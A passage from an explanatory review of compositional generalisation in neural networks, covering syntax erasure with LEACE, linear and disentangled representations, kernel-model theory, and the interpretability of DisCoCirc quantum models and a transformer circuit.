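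### Erasing the syntax

Kumon and Yanaka then asked what the subnetworks relied on. If a network understands "gave the girl in the room a hat" by combining the phrase's parts, it has to represent that "in the room" belongs with "the girl", and it should fail without that information.

Kumon and Yanaka removed the information with a method called LEACE. They first labelled the words in 9,000 sentences, marking the beginnings and ends of phrases in one version and grammatical relations such as subject and object in another. LEACE changes the network's activations so that no linear classifier can predict these labels better than one that always gives the same answer, while disturbing everything else as little as possible. They applied it to each layer in turn, so that later layers received the altered activations and couldn't easily recover the erased information. They could erase information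 about all the syntactic labels or only those for one kind of phrase.

When Kumon and Yanaka erased all the information about phrase boundaries, the accuracy of the indirect-object subnetworks fell almost to zero in both parsing and translation. Erasing all the grammatical relations did the same in parsing, but not in translation. These results show that the subnetworks depended on syntax in general. But accuracy fell much less when Kumon and Yanaka erased only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects. A fully compositional solution needs this information, so its accuracy should have fallen almost to zero without it. They conclude that the subnetworks got some of these sentences right in another way, and call that part of the solution non-compositional.

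The non-compositional solution seems to have developed early. In translation, the accuracy remaining after the erasure changed little beyond 200 rounds of training, while the intact subnetwork's accuracy kept rising until training stopped at 500. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the networks learned this solution first and only gradually learned to use the syntax.

They also report that erasure lowered performance less in parsing than in translation, and conclude that parsing relied more on syntax. By the logic of the rest of the study, a smaller drop should mean less reliance on syntax, so this conclusion is hard to accept as it stands.

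On the subject sentences, by contrast, erasing only the information about phrases on subjects reduced accuracy almost as much as erasing all the phrase boundaries. These subnetworks weren't right very often, but when they were, it was apparently for the expected reason. Accuracy improved considerably, especially in parsing, when Kumon and Yanaka erased the information about phrases on direct objects, because the subnetworks had learned too well that such phrases go there. The pattern is also harder because no training sentence has such a phrase near the beginning, so the network has to handle a new position in the sentence as well as a new grammatical role.

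Together, the two patterns count against the expectation that good generalisation goes with compositional internals. The subnetworks that scored over 90% relied partly on something other than the rule, while those that seemed to follow the rule scored 57.0% and 12.4%.

### What "non-compositional" means here

This conclusion depends on the erasure having removed the right information and nothing more. LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers will fail, so a network could still use information encoded nonlinearly. Kumon and Yanaka reply that erasing all the syntax usually brought accuracy close to zero, which suggests that most of the useful information was linear. They also trained new linear probes on the encoder's final layer after each erasure. In nearly every case, the probes labelled no sentence entirely correctly, and the highest score was 9.7% of sentences. This check is lenient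 because a probe could label most of the words in every sentence correctly and still score zero.

To test whether the erasure had damaged anything else, a probe translated the main words of each sentence one at a time, which requires no syntax. For the whole network, erasing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 88.8%, and erasing the grammatical relations lowered it to 90.0%. The largest drop in any subnetwork was about seven points. The erasure therefore seems to have damaged mostly syntax.

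The label "non-compositional" is more doubtful. Kumon and Yanaka apply it to any solution that doesn't use the features they erased, but a network might have other ways to combine the parts. In the example sentences, the phrase comes straight after the noun it modifies, so a network could attach "in the room" to the noun just before it without representing that this noun is an indirect object. This would give the right answer for "the girl in the room", and it is a rule about parts and their arrangement, though not the one the experimenters had in mind. The experiment shows that the subnetworks can succeed without one particular piece of syntactic information, but leaves open whether they can do so without any reusable parts.

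Kumon and Yanaka also tried to make the rule easier to learn by adding training sentences in which relative clauses, such as "who is in the room", modify both direct and indirect objects. These sentences gave the networks evidence that the two kinds of object can take the same kinds of modifier. Accuracy on the indirect-object pattern rose by about 40% in both tasks, this time without any mask. When they erased the information about phrases modifying indirect objects, accuracy was only slightly higher than it had been without the added sentences, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the networks using that information.

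## Are separable internal representations enough for generalising?

The lookup-table network in the colour-and-shape example had a clean code for each factor and still misnamed every new object. That network was hypothetical and designed to fail, but ordinary training can produce networks with much the same fault. Whether clean codes help depends on what "clean" means and on how the rest of the network must use them.

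### Decodable, disentangled and linear

A factor such as shape is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. A representation is disentangled if each factor has its own coordinates. It is linear if the activations for an object are the sum of one vector for each of its parts:

z(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape)

The table gives three possible codes for four objects, each using two numbers.

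| Object | Disentangled | Linear only | Decodable only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 4) | (4, −4) | (0, 4) |
| Blue circle | (4, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 0) |
| Blue square | (4, 4) | (8, 0) | (4, 1) |

In the disentangled code, the first number gives the colour and the second gives the shape. This code is also linear, as all disentangled codes are, because (4, 4) is (4, 0) plus (0, 4). In the next column, blue adds (4, 4) and square adds (4, −4), so the code is linear even though both numbers depend on both factors. The last code isn't linear, because the blue square is at (4, 1) instead of (4, 4). A probe can still read the shape from it, because the second number is 0 for circles and at least 1 for squares.

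Suppose we train a probe on only the first three objects. A common kind of probe puts its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. With the last code, the boundary for shape is at 2, so the probe classifies the blue square as a circle. If we had trained it on all four objects, the boundary would have been at 0.5 and the probe would have made no mistakes. With the other two codes, training on three objects is enough for the probe to classify all four correctly.

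Linear codes can fail too. Suppose the red circle is at (0, 0), being blue adds (4, 0) and being square adds (−3, 1), so the blue square is at (1, 1). A colour probe trained on the other three objects has its boundary where the first number is 2, so it classifies the blue square as red. This happens because the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and it couldn't happen if they were at right angles. Someone who knew the code was linear could have avoided the mistake by calculating the blue square's position as the blue circle plus the red square minus the red circle.

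### When training produces a linear code

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied when networks learn codes like these. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to name two properties of an image, such as a handwritten digit and its colour. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in training with k values of the other property. With n = 3 and k = 2, the network was almost perfectly accurate on familiar combinations, but on new combinations its accuracy at naming digits fell by around 78%. The drop was much smaller for some other properties, such as 3% for the orientation of a shape.

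With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy still fell by 60–80% on new ones. The main version of this test was rather unfair, because each value was paired with only one other. If every red object is a circle, a network can't learn to tell redness from roundness, however many images it sees. But more images also didn't help in a further test on photographs, where each value was paired with two others.

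Training on more combinations helped. On coloured digits, accuracy on new combinations rose from 66.0% when each value had four of its ten possible partners in training to 95.1% when it had eight. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases.

| Share of combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Structure of the code | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Under 80% | Entangled | About chance |
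| 25–75% | 100% | Starting to become linear | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% | Strongly linear | Over 90% on most datasets |

The probes in this table were trained on every combination, including those left out of the network's training. In the middle phase they decoded both properties perfectly, but the network still got a fifth to two fifths of new combinations wrong, so the "decodable only" problem does occur in a real network.

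To measure linearity, Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each value and computed

R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − (u + v)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

where f(x) is the network's code for image x, u and v are the vectors for its two values, and f̄ is the average code. An R² of 1 means that the sums of part vectors reproduce the codes exactly. In the last phase it was above 0.8. Linearity and generalisation rose together, but the variety of the training data could have caused both, so this doesn't establish that one produced the other. The accuracies are also a little optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues chose the best stage of training by looking at the test scores.

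### The theorem and its assumptions

Uselis and colleagues also prove that, with a perfectly linear code, two partners per value are enough for a linear classifier to get every other combination right. The theorem assumes that:

- the code is exactly linear for every combination, including those missing from training
- the part vectors for two properties with n values each span 2n − 1 dimensions, which keeps the directions for one property separate from those for the other
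- the training set contains equally many images of each of its combinations, with everything else about the images varying evenly

The proof extends the trick for finding the blue square. Suppose the training set has red circles and triangles, yellow triangles and squares, and green squares and circles. It has no red squares, but

red square = red triangle − yellow triangle + yellow square

because the yellows cancel and so do the triangles. Similar chains give the other two missing objects. Once the codes for all the combinations are known, one can build a classifier that separates them.

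The arrangement of the training pairs also matters. If red and yellow appeared only with circles and triangles, and green and blue only with squares and stars, every value would have two partners, but no chain of pairs would connect red to square. Uselis and colleagues avoid this by arranging the pairs in a ring. They state in their proof that the resulting equations have a unique solution, which isn't quite true, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape gives another solution. The theorem still holds, because they also show that the centred vectors for each property sum to zero, which rules out such shifts.

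The assumption about missing combinations already includes most of the generalising, because a network that turns pictures of red squares into exactly the right sum has done that work before the classifier is applied. When Uselis and colleagues built classifiers this way on pretrained vision models, the best model for each dataset exceeded 90% on at least one property, often colour, but none was perfect throughout.

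In a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) look for the conditions under which ordinary training of the classifier would work. They consider properties with two values each and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on a fixed code. They require the classifier to be right on every combination and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learns from. One type of permitted set contains just over half of the combinations. Another contains one starting object and, for each property, a variant that differs only in that property.

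Under these conditions the code must be linear, and the vectors for changing one property must be at right angles to those for changing another. These two requirements are also sufficient. The example with the vectors (4, 0) and (−3, 1) meets the first but not the second. Demanding identical probabilities is strict, since a classifier could be right about every object without them.

The representations in pretrained vision models are only partly linear. Their linear scores were between about 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with higher scores tended to do better on new combinations.

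### Disentanglement scores

In 2022, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel, in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, found no tendency for more disentangled models to generalise better, even though a disentangled code is linear, with its factors at right angles. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The β-VAE, a popular design, has a setting β that controls a penalty on the compressed code, meant to give each factor its own number.

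Xu and colleagues trained these models without labels on a tenth of the images in a dataset. They then fitted simple linear models to the resulting codes, using only 500 labelled images in the main comparison, and tested them on new combinations of properties such as shape, size and position. None of four standard disentanglement scores correlated positively with generalisation. Raising β generally raised the scores but made generalisation worse, and in most cases the best setting was zero, which removes the pressure to disentangle. The activations just before or after the compressed code were often more useful than the code.

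This is good evidence against using the scores as a substitute for testing new combinations, but weaker evidence against disentanglement, because a high β also restricts how much information the code can hold. A model might score well for separating shape and position while losing some of the detail that a classifier needs. A cleaner test would start from a code that is perfectly disentangled and has lost no information.

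### Drawing a spot in a new place

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* by supplying the separable representation themselves. A network received a horizontal position x and a vertical position y through separate input units, and had to draw a 28 × 28 image with one blurred spot at that position. They tried several encodings, ranging from a single unit per coordinate to a row of 28. The training set left out every image with its spot in a central square, but included each value of x and y in other images.

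The networks could draw spots in familiar places but largely failed inside the square, whichever encoding they used. They typically drew several spots at once, lined up with the correct x or the correct y. Liang and colleagues found that the result was close to a blend of training images:

output(x, y) ≈ output(x, average y) + output(average x, y)

So the network had apparently memorised its training images and, given a new pair of coordinates, overlaid the ones that matched either coordinate.

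To see what happened to the clean input, Liang and colleagues measured how separate x and y remained in each layer:

factorisation = 1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy)

Here g_xx measures how much the activations change when the spot moves sideways, g_yy does the same for vertical moves, and g_xy measures the overlap between the two changes. The score is 1 when the changes are at right angles, and it can't go below 0.5. The score and the accuracy of linear probes for x and y both declined gradually from layer to layer, as the network began mixing the coordinates again in its later layers.

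Liang and colleagues blame the failure on this mixing, but that may not be the whole explanation. They also trained a network to draw a rotated figure 4, leaving out the angles between 160° and 200°. For the missing angles, the network drew a blend of the images at the two ends of the gap. Its internal codes stayed smooth and showed no significant distortion, so memorising can evidently harm generalisation without warping them much.

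Two remedies worked. One began with a change to the architecture, so that each value of x and each value of y first produced its own 28 × 28 grid. With this change alone, the network had the lowest error in familiar places but the highest in new ones. Liang and colleagues therefore added two penalties that pushed each grid towards a simple pattern such as a stripe. With both penalties, the network had the lowest error in new places and kept its error in familiar places low.

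The other remedy was to add pictures of single stripes to the training data, a vertical one for each x and a horizontal one for each y, without changing the network. A network trained only on stripes drew a plus sign when given a new pair of coordinates. When the training data also included some ordinary spots, all outside the held-out region, the network learned to keep only the area where the stripes cross.

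Including stripes also greatly reduced the data the network needed. Liang and colleagues counted the images required to reach 90% accuracy in placing the spot, for images N pixels wide. The number grew roughly as N³ with spots alone, but in proportion to N with stripes included. About 2N stripes and 7N spots were then enough, or about 56 stripes and 196 spots for N = 28.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the network has to represent each factor in its output space, here as a pattern of pixels. The results support this conclusion for this task, but it is an open question whether it carries over to language, where the output has no such obvious layout.

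### What a fixed representation can compute

The overlaid spots fit a theory by Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*. It concerns kernel models, in which the internal representation is fixed and only the final weights are learned. Some very wide neural networks behave approximately like this. A kernel model's output is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples:

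f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where K is the similarity and the weights aᵢ come from training. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that K depends only on how many parts two inputs have in common. A red circle is then exactly as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. A code with a separate unit for each colour and each shape has this property.

Consider a new pair, say a red triangle. No training example shares both of its parts, so each one shares the colour, the shape or neither. The examples that share the colour contribute an amount that depends only on "red", and those that share the shape contribute an amount that depends only on "triangle". Leaving aside a constant, the output for a new pair is therefore

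f(colour, shape) = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape)

For a pair that did occur in training, the sum has a further term f₁₂(colour, shape), which allows the model to memorise any answer but doesn't help with new pairs. If the inputs have three or more parts, the sum for a new input can also include a term for any smaller combination of its parts that occurred together in training.

A model of this kind can learn to add. Suppose each symbol stands for a hidden number, and the task is to report the sum of two symbols' numbers. If f₁ and f₂ give the two hidden numbers, the model gives the correct sum for every new pair.

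It can't learn to recognise equivalence. Suppose six items belong to two groups, A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other, and the model should give a positive number for two items from the same group and a negative number otherwise. A person who knows that A goes with B and B goes with C can infer that A goes with C. If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all missing from training, the model needs

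f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0

f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0

The two sums in the first line add up to a positive number, and the two in the second add up to a negative number. But both lines contain the same four terms, so their totals must be equal. Therefore no choice of f₁ and f₂ can satisfy both lines, however clean the code for each item is.

The model can solve a similar-looking task, inferring A > C from A > B and B > C, by giving each item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other.

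Drawing a spot is not an additive task, because the brightness of each pixel is the product of a vertical stripe and a horizontal one. Adding the stripes gives a plus sign instead. The networks of Liang and colleagues weren't kernel models, but their errors had the same additive form. A network that changes its internal representation during training can in principle escape this additive limit, and theirs did when the training data helped enough.

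### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

Even when the right sum exists, training may not find it. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways in which this happens.

The first is memorisation leak. Gradient descent on a kernel model finds the solution with the smallest total squared weight, which usually spreads the weight over every useful feature. If the representation encodes specific pairs as well as single parts, the term for each training pair supplies some of that pair's answer. New pairs have no such term, so that portion of their answer is missing.

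For a family of addition tasks, Lippl and Stachenfeld calculate the loss exactly. The model's answer for a new pair is the true total multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S measures how strongly the representation encodes each single part, and it is 0.5 if the representation doesn't encode pairs. The training set contains every pair that includes at least one of p chosen symbols. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so a total of 5 is scaled down to 3.3. With p = 3, m rises to about 0.86 and the answer to 4.3. With S = 0.5, m is 1 and the total stays at 5.

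Lippl and Stachenfeld tested this in ordinary deep networks, using pairs of images in place of symbols. The answers for new pairs were again too small by a roughly constant proportion. They improved with larger training sets, as the formula predicts, and also when the two images were further apart, which made a convolutional network less likely to encode them as a pair.

Shortcut bias arises when something simpler than the rule predicts most of the training answers. In one task, the answer depends on one of two features, and a context cue determines which. Each feature has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The hardest version leaves out of training every case in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1.

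In context 1, where the first feature decides, 27 of the 36 combinations of features remain in training, and the answer is category 1 in 18 of them. In context 2, the answer is category 2 in 18 of 27. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training cases right from the context alone and memorise the exceptions. Relying on the context alone gives the wrong answer on every held-out case.

A correct sum does exist here, with one term for the context and the first feature together and another for the context and the second feature. Kernel models either found this sum and scored 100% or missed it and scored 0%, depending on the depth of the network behind the representation and the type of nonlinearity it used. All three types of deep network that Lippl and Stachenfeld trained did worse than chance on the hardest version, but better than chance on easier versions, which left out fewer combinations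 and so made the context less informative. This sensitivity may be one reason earlier studies of disentanglement disagreed so much.

### A code that the network does not use

The transformer in Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, is a harder case to explain, because it had worked out a usable code for itself. It received some inputs and outputs of an unknown function and had to predict the output for one more input. Each function was a small network whose weights were a mixture of six fixed modules:

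W = z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + … + z₆θ₆

The θs are the modules and the zs are the amounts of each. Every function used two modules. Training covered 12 of the 15 possible pairs, and the test used the other three.

The transformer did fairly well on functions made from familiar pairs but failed on those made from new pairs. Yet a linear probe trained only on familiar pairs could read the amounts z from the transformer's activations even for new pairs, so the "decodable only" problem doesn't explain the failure. The activations contained the information in a form that carried over to new combinations, but the transformer didn't use it properly to make its predictions.

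Kobayashi and colleagues then changed the architecture so that the transformer had to compress what it had inferred about the function into a code of six numbers. A second component turned this code into the weights of a small network, which computed the answer. With inference and execution separated, the system generalised to the new pairs.

Two further tests suggest that only the modified system had learned the modules. It failed completely on functions that weren't built from them, while the ordinary transformer did modestly well, presumably by estimating each function directly from the examples. Kobayashi and colleagues also divided six modules into two groups of three and trained both systems only on pairs within a group. The modified system became much worse at generalising, while the ordinary transformer, which was already failing, hardly changed. Links between the training pairs mattered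 much as they do for the ring in the linear theorem.

Kobayashi and colleagues show by construction that a transformer can carry out the modified system's solution, but training didn't find it. However, the successful design closely copies the process that generated the functions, and for most real tasks nobody knows that process in advance.

### Which conditions are enough

Decodability alone isn't enough even to name the parts of a new object. A linear code with its factors at right angles is enough for that task if the code keeps this form for new combinations and the classifier is linear. A disentangled code is always of this kind. Tasks that add up a value for each part need slightly stronger conditions, because the answers shrink if the representation also encodes specific pairs of parts.

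When the parts interact, as they do in drawing a spot, judging equivalence or running a function built from modules, no property of the internal representation is enough for generalising by itself. The later layers also have to combine the parts correctly, and whether they learn to do so depends on the architecture and the training examples. In models whose parts are fixed by grammar, much of how the parts combine is set in advance, because the grammar also determines how they connect.

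## Does a model built from readable parts generalise?

DisCoCirc is a method for building models of this kind. Every word is a separate component with its own learned settings, and the grammar of a text determines how the components connect. Quantinuum, the quantum computing company where Duneau works, says in *Compositional Intelligence* that explicit structure improves both interpretability and generalisation. Duneau's 2025 experiments are a good test of the claim about generalisation, because the models have readable parts by design but could still generalise well or badly.

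### From a story to an answer

A DisCoCirc model turns a story into something like a wiring diagram. Each person, place and object has its own wire, and each verb is a box on the wires of the things it involves. The boxes are learned and do all the computing. According to *A Pipeline For Discourse Circuits From CCG* (2023), grammar in such models serves to direct the flow of meaning between words.

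Suppose the story is "Alice moved to the park" and the question is "Is Alice in the park?" The model answers in four steps:

1. "Alice" and "the park" each start a wire. The wire carries a learned state, which is in effect a short list of numbers.
2. "To" is a box with a hole in it, and "moved" fills the hole. Together they make "moved to", which takes in both wires and changes their states.
3. The question becomes two statements, "Alice is in the park" and "Alice is not in the park". Each has a learned state of its own.
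4. The model measures how much the story's final state overlaps with each statement and picks the statement with the greater overlap. If the overlaps were 0.9 and 0.1, the answer would be yes.

If the story continues with "Alice grabbed the milk", the milk gets a wire, and a "grabbed" box connects that wire to Alice's wire. The question doesn't mention milk, so the model discards the milk wire before comparing. If Bill then goes to the park, the "to" box appears again on the wires for Bill and the park. Once the model has learned its boxes, it can assemble them to represent a story of any length without further training.

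### The stories and the models

The stories come from bAbI, a set of 20 simple question-answering tasks. Weston, Bordes and colleagues generated the stories for *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) by simulating a small world, much like an old text adventure game. In an example from *Dyna-bAbI* (2021), a later extension, the event move(john, park) becomes the sentence "John moved to the park."

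Duneau used task 6, a set of yes-or-no questions that can each be answered from a single sentence in the story. The original stories average 6.27 sentences, according to *What's my model inside of?* (2024). Duneau's extended version has eight people, eight places and four objects. People move between places and pick things up or put them down, but only the last move of the person asked about affects the answer.

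Duneau built two kinds of model from the same diagrams. In the quantum models, each wire carries one qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, and each box is a small quantum circuit with adjustable settings. The wires combine through the tensor product, the operation Smolensky used to bind fillers to roles. Duneau simulated these circuits on an ordinary computer.

In the neural models, each wire carries a list of up to 50 numbers, and each box is a small neural network. Some of these networks are linear and others include a nonlinear step. The models combine wires by placing their lists side by side. They measure the overlap between two lists by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results.

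### How well they generalised

The table gives the best models' compositionality scores, which start from training accuracy and subtract a penalty for any drop on held-out stories.

| Test | What is new in the held-out stories | Quantum | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Greater length | About 0.52 | About 0.52 |
| Substitutivity | More synonyms, such as "journeyed" for "went" | About 0.65 | About 0.65 |
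| Systematicity | More unfamiliar pairings of people and places | Above 0.6 | At most 0.5 |

On the first two tests, the models got about 90–97% of the training stories right and 70–80% of the held-out ones. The held-out scores are well above guessing, so the models had learned something useful, but they were far from mastering a task with such a simple rule. Substitutivity may not be a separate weakness, because the stories with more synonyms also tended to be longer.

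On the systematicity test, the nonlinear neural model overfitted the training stories and its accuracy fell to chance on the held-out ones, while the quantum models' accuracy stayed fairly flat as the pairings became less familiar. Duneau notes that these data can't distinguish Hadley's weak level of systematicity from his strong one, so it isn't clear how demanding the test was.

These figures slightly favour the models, because Duneau chose the best version of each using a validation set that included some stories of the harder, held-out kind. When Duneau retrained the productivity models on five different portions of the data, the scores were generally lower, partly because there were fewer validation stories to choose with. The standard quantum design's scores varied the most between portions.

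In Duneau's overgeneralisation test, when up to 30% of the training answers were wrong, the quantum model answered the mislabelled stories correctly about as often as the others. It was therefore mostly following a rule instead of memorising. When more of the answers were wrong, it began to memorise the errors. The neural model showed no clear trend. Even when all its training answers were correct, its accuracy dropped on fresh stories of familiar lengths by about as much as when half of the answers were wrong, so it was probably memorising many of the correct answers too.

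All these models divide a story into the same words and connect them by the same grammar, yet their accuracy on held-out stories ranges from chance to about 80%. Readable parts alone therefore aren't enough for good generalisation. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the differences, because the quantum and neural models differ in how their wires combine, what their boxes can compute and how much tuning they needed.

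Related models have also had mixed results. DisCoCat, the predecessor of DisCoCirc, builds representations of single sentences from their grammar. In *Compositional Concept Generalization with Variational Quantum Circuits*, Hawashin, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) report that earlier work with this type of model had negative results on compositional generalisation, and conjecture that quantum versions would do better because they are easier to train. In *Mu-DisCoCat*, Abbaszadeh (2026) has since reported compositional generalisation with a quantum version. The same grammatical structure may therefore generalise under one training method but not another.

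### Reading one model from fragments

Duneau then examined the quantum model from the productivity test to find out why it struggled with longer stories. Duneau attached the same statement, such as "Andrew is in the park", to two story fragments and measured how much the results overlapped. An overlap near 1 means that the fragments are interchangeable for that statement, and an overlap near 0 means that they are entirely different. A reader who understands the stories can tell which value the model should give.

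The people all had nearly the same starting state, and so did the places. The model can still distinguish them because each person and place has a separate wire. The model had sorted the movement verbs into two groups, although they should all be synonyms. Verbs in the larger group left a person's state almost unchanged, so "to" presumably provided most of the connection between a person and a place.

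The model handled the simplest stories almost perfectly. After "Andrew moves to the park", the overlap was close to its maximum for "Andrew is in the park" and close to its minimum for "Andrew is not in the park". The model also gave the right answer when Andrew and the park were present but nothing had happened, a case that never occurs in the data.

Longer fragments gave it more trouble. In this table, the question is always whether Andrew is in the park.

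| First fragment | Second fragment | Overlap should be | Overlap was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew goes to the park | Andrew goes to the kitchen | Low | Near 0 |
| Andrew goes to the park | Clara goes to the park | Low | Near 0 for "is not in", high for "is in" |
| Andrew goes to the park, then the kitchen | Andrew goes to the kitchen, then the park | Low | Fairly high |
| Andrew goes to the kitchen, then the park | Andrew goes to the park | High | About 0.5 |
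| Clara goes to the park, then Andrew does | Andrew goes to the park, then Clara does | High | Low |
| Andrew goes to the park, then Clara does | Andrew goes to the park | High | About 0.5 |
| Andrew picks up an object, then goes to the park | Andrew goes to the park | High | High |

The model could tell the park from the kitchen and could ignore someone picking up an object, though it was worse at ignoring someone putting one down. It was much less reliable about who had gone where. When the statement was "Andrew is in the park", replacing Andrew with Clara made little difference. Duneau concludes that the model had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the park?"

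If that is right, the model should go wrong when somebody else is in the park. Duneau sorted its answers by how many sentences mentioned the place in question and found roughly this pattern. When another person was there, the model tended to answer incorrectly, most often by saying yes when the answer was no. Longer stories usually mention that place in more sentences, which explains why accuracy fell as stories got longer.

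Duneau suspects that the shorter stories were biased. In a short story, "Is somebody in the park?" often has the same answer as "Is Andrew in the park?", because few other people have had time to go there. The training results fit that suspicion, since models that began with short stories and gradually received longer ones overfitted the most on the productivity test. This bias looks like a case of the shortcut bias that Lippl and Stachenfeld describe.

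So a researcher understood this model well enough to explain why it failed to generalise. The explanation is approximate, and sorting the errors would have been enough to reveal the mistaken yeses. But the fragments also show where the errors come from: the positive statement barely reflects who has moved, while the negative one does. Duneau didn't check whether the change in the negative overlap pushes the answer in the right direction, and analysed only this one model in such detail.

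The fragments also point to a limitation of the quantum boxes. A quantum operation without spare qubits to discard is reversible, so it can't erase anything. When Andrew moves from the kitchen to the park, a trace of the kitchen visit remains, although the correct rule would erase it. This can't fully explain the low scores, because the neural boxes can erase information and did no better on longer stories.

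### When the label on a part is wrong

Duneau's talk slides, *Compositionality in NLP*, describe a decomposed model as "many labelled black boxes". In DisCoCirc, each box belongs to a word, which provides its label. But the wiring doesn't ensure that a box does what its label suggests. The component for "Andrew is in the park" behaved more like one for "somebody is in the park".

Whether this model counts as compositionally interpretable therefore depends on the definition. It qualifies under Duneau's because it computes its answers from the words and their arrangement. Gauderis and colleagues also require each part's label to match what the part does, so under their definition the model does not qualify until someone corrects the labels.

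Under the stricter definition, readable parts can guarantee generalisation, but only in a rather trivial way. If every box did exactly what its word means in these stories, the model would answer correctly for every story, however long, because the right answer follows from those meanings. But it is hard to get training to produce such boxes, and choosing the right wiring doesn't ensure that it will.

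### The smaller models of 2024

An earlier study shows that the two properties can coincide in DisCoCirc. In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) trained quantum models to tell whether two people in a story were going in the same direction. The training stories were texts such as "Bob walks north. Alice walks south. Bob follows Alice." and had at most eight people.

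In the easier version, people could walk only north or south. The model got every simulated story right, including those with up to 20 people. Duneau and colleagues then ran some of the circuits, for stories with up to 30 people, on a trapped-ion quantum computer and found no significant drop in accuracy.

They had made the task easier in several ways. They replaced every name with the word "person", so the model didn't have to learn each name separately. They also defined "goes in the opposite direction of" as "follows" and then "turns around", instead of leaving the model to learn it. Each person had only two possible directions, which fit into one qubit.

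The model had a perfect test score, but it was small enough for Duneau and colleagues to draw what each box did, and this exposed a weakness. The state of a qubit can be pictured as a point on or inside a sphere. North and south were near opposite poles, and "turns around" rotated the sphere by about half a turn. Thirty of these turns should cancel out, but they had nearly the same effect as one, so each was off by about 180/30 = 6 degrees. After 15 in a row, the error would reach 90 degrees and the model would do no better than chance. In practice, "follows" usually corrected the error by pushing the state back towards the nearer pole.

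Duneau and colleagues also trained this version on five different divisions of the data. All five models were perfect on the training stories and on new stories of the same size, but one did worse on larger stories. This bears on Duneau's later suggestion that a model with the right syntax needs only correct training answers to be right everywhere. The five models had the same wiring, so the difference must lie in what their boxes had learned. The final answer depends only on which statement has the greater overlap, so a box can be slightly wrong without changing the answer to any short story, but the same small errors may add up in a longer one.

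The harder version allowed all four compass directions. The boxes showed that the model had nearly merged north with west and south with east, so it was effectively still working with two directions. Four directions take two bits of information, and each person had only one qubit. The model's accuracy still looked decent, staying above 80% on larger stories in exact simulations, because few stories ended with the two people at right angles to each other.

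Duneau and colleagues confirmed this by adding a sentence to the end of each story. Adding "turns left" or "turns right" for one of the people reduced accuracy, because it put more pairs at right angles. Making one person follow the other raised accuracy to 100%. They also designed a model by hand that solves the task perfectly with two qubits per person, so the way the parts were connected was adequate, but the parts had too little capacity.

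The baselines were a transformer, a recurrent network and GPT-4, and all three did little better than guessing on most of the larger stories. This is weak evidence that built-in structure helps. The transformer got only about 66% of its training stories right, so it had barely learned the task. It also had to learn 30 names and received none of the built-in definitions. The GPT-4 results date from April 2024 and don't show how current models would do.

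The 2025 stories are more varied than these, but they still use only 20 nouns and a handful of verbs, and the models are tiny. It is hard to know how well either property would hold in a DisCoCirc model trained on ordinary text. In both studies, the researchers decided in advance that words would be the parts and that grammar would connect them, so training only had to determine what each box in the diagram did. An ordinary network starts without such a diagram, so researchers have to find any parts that training produces.

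## Can the mechanism be read when a network does generalise?

Several groups have looked for such parts in networks that had already passed a test of generalisation. The most complete account is Tang, Lake and Jazayeri's *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025). They studied a small transformer that infers the meanings of made-up symbols from examples, much like Lake and Baroni's network. They traced its answers to a handful of attention heads and worked out what each head contributes.

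### Five steps from question to answer

Each problem consists of a question and some examples. An example may give the colour for a symbol, such as A = red, or show what a function does, such as C S D = pink yellow. If C is yellow and D is pink, the function S evidently swaps the order of the two colours. Other functions repeat colours or produce up to five of them. As in Lake and Baroni's puzzles, the meanings of the symbols and functions change from one problem to the next.

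The transformer has an encoder, which processes the question and the examples, and a decoder, which produces the answer one colour at a time. Each has two layers with eight attention heads per layer. After training on 10,000 problems, the network got 98% of 2,000 new ones right. A new problem could reuse some colours or functions from training, but not the whole combination. The problems were random, so every symbol had almost certainly played every role in training. This is therefore probably a test of weak systematicity on Hadley's scale.

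An attention head compares a query from the position that receives information with a key from each position that could supply it, and copies mostly from the positions whose keys match. Suppose the question is "B S A" and the examples are A = red, B = blue, C = yellow, D = pink and C S D = pink yellow. The network reaches the answer, "red blue", in five steps:

1. The Question-Broadcast Head gives each symbol in the examples its position in the question. The A in "A = red" receives "third", and the B in "B = blue" receives "first".
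2. The Primitive-Pairing Head passes these positions from the symbols to their colours. Red now carries "third" and blue carries "first".
3. Two heads process the function example. For pink, the Primitive-Retrieval Head passes on the position of D and the Function-Retrieval Head passes on the position of S. Comparing the two shows that D comes third in "C S D", so pink carries "third". Yellow carries "first" for the same reason.
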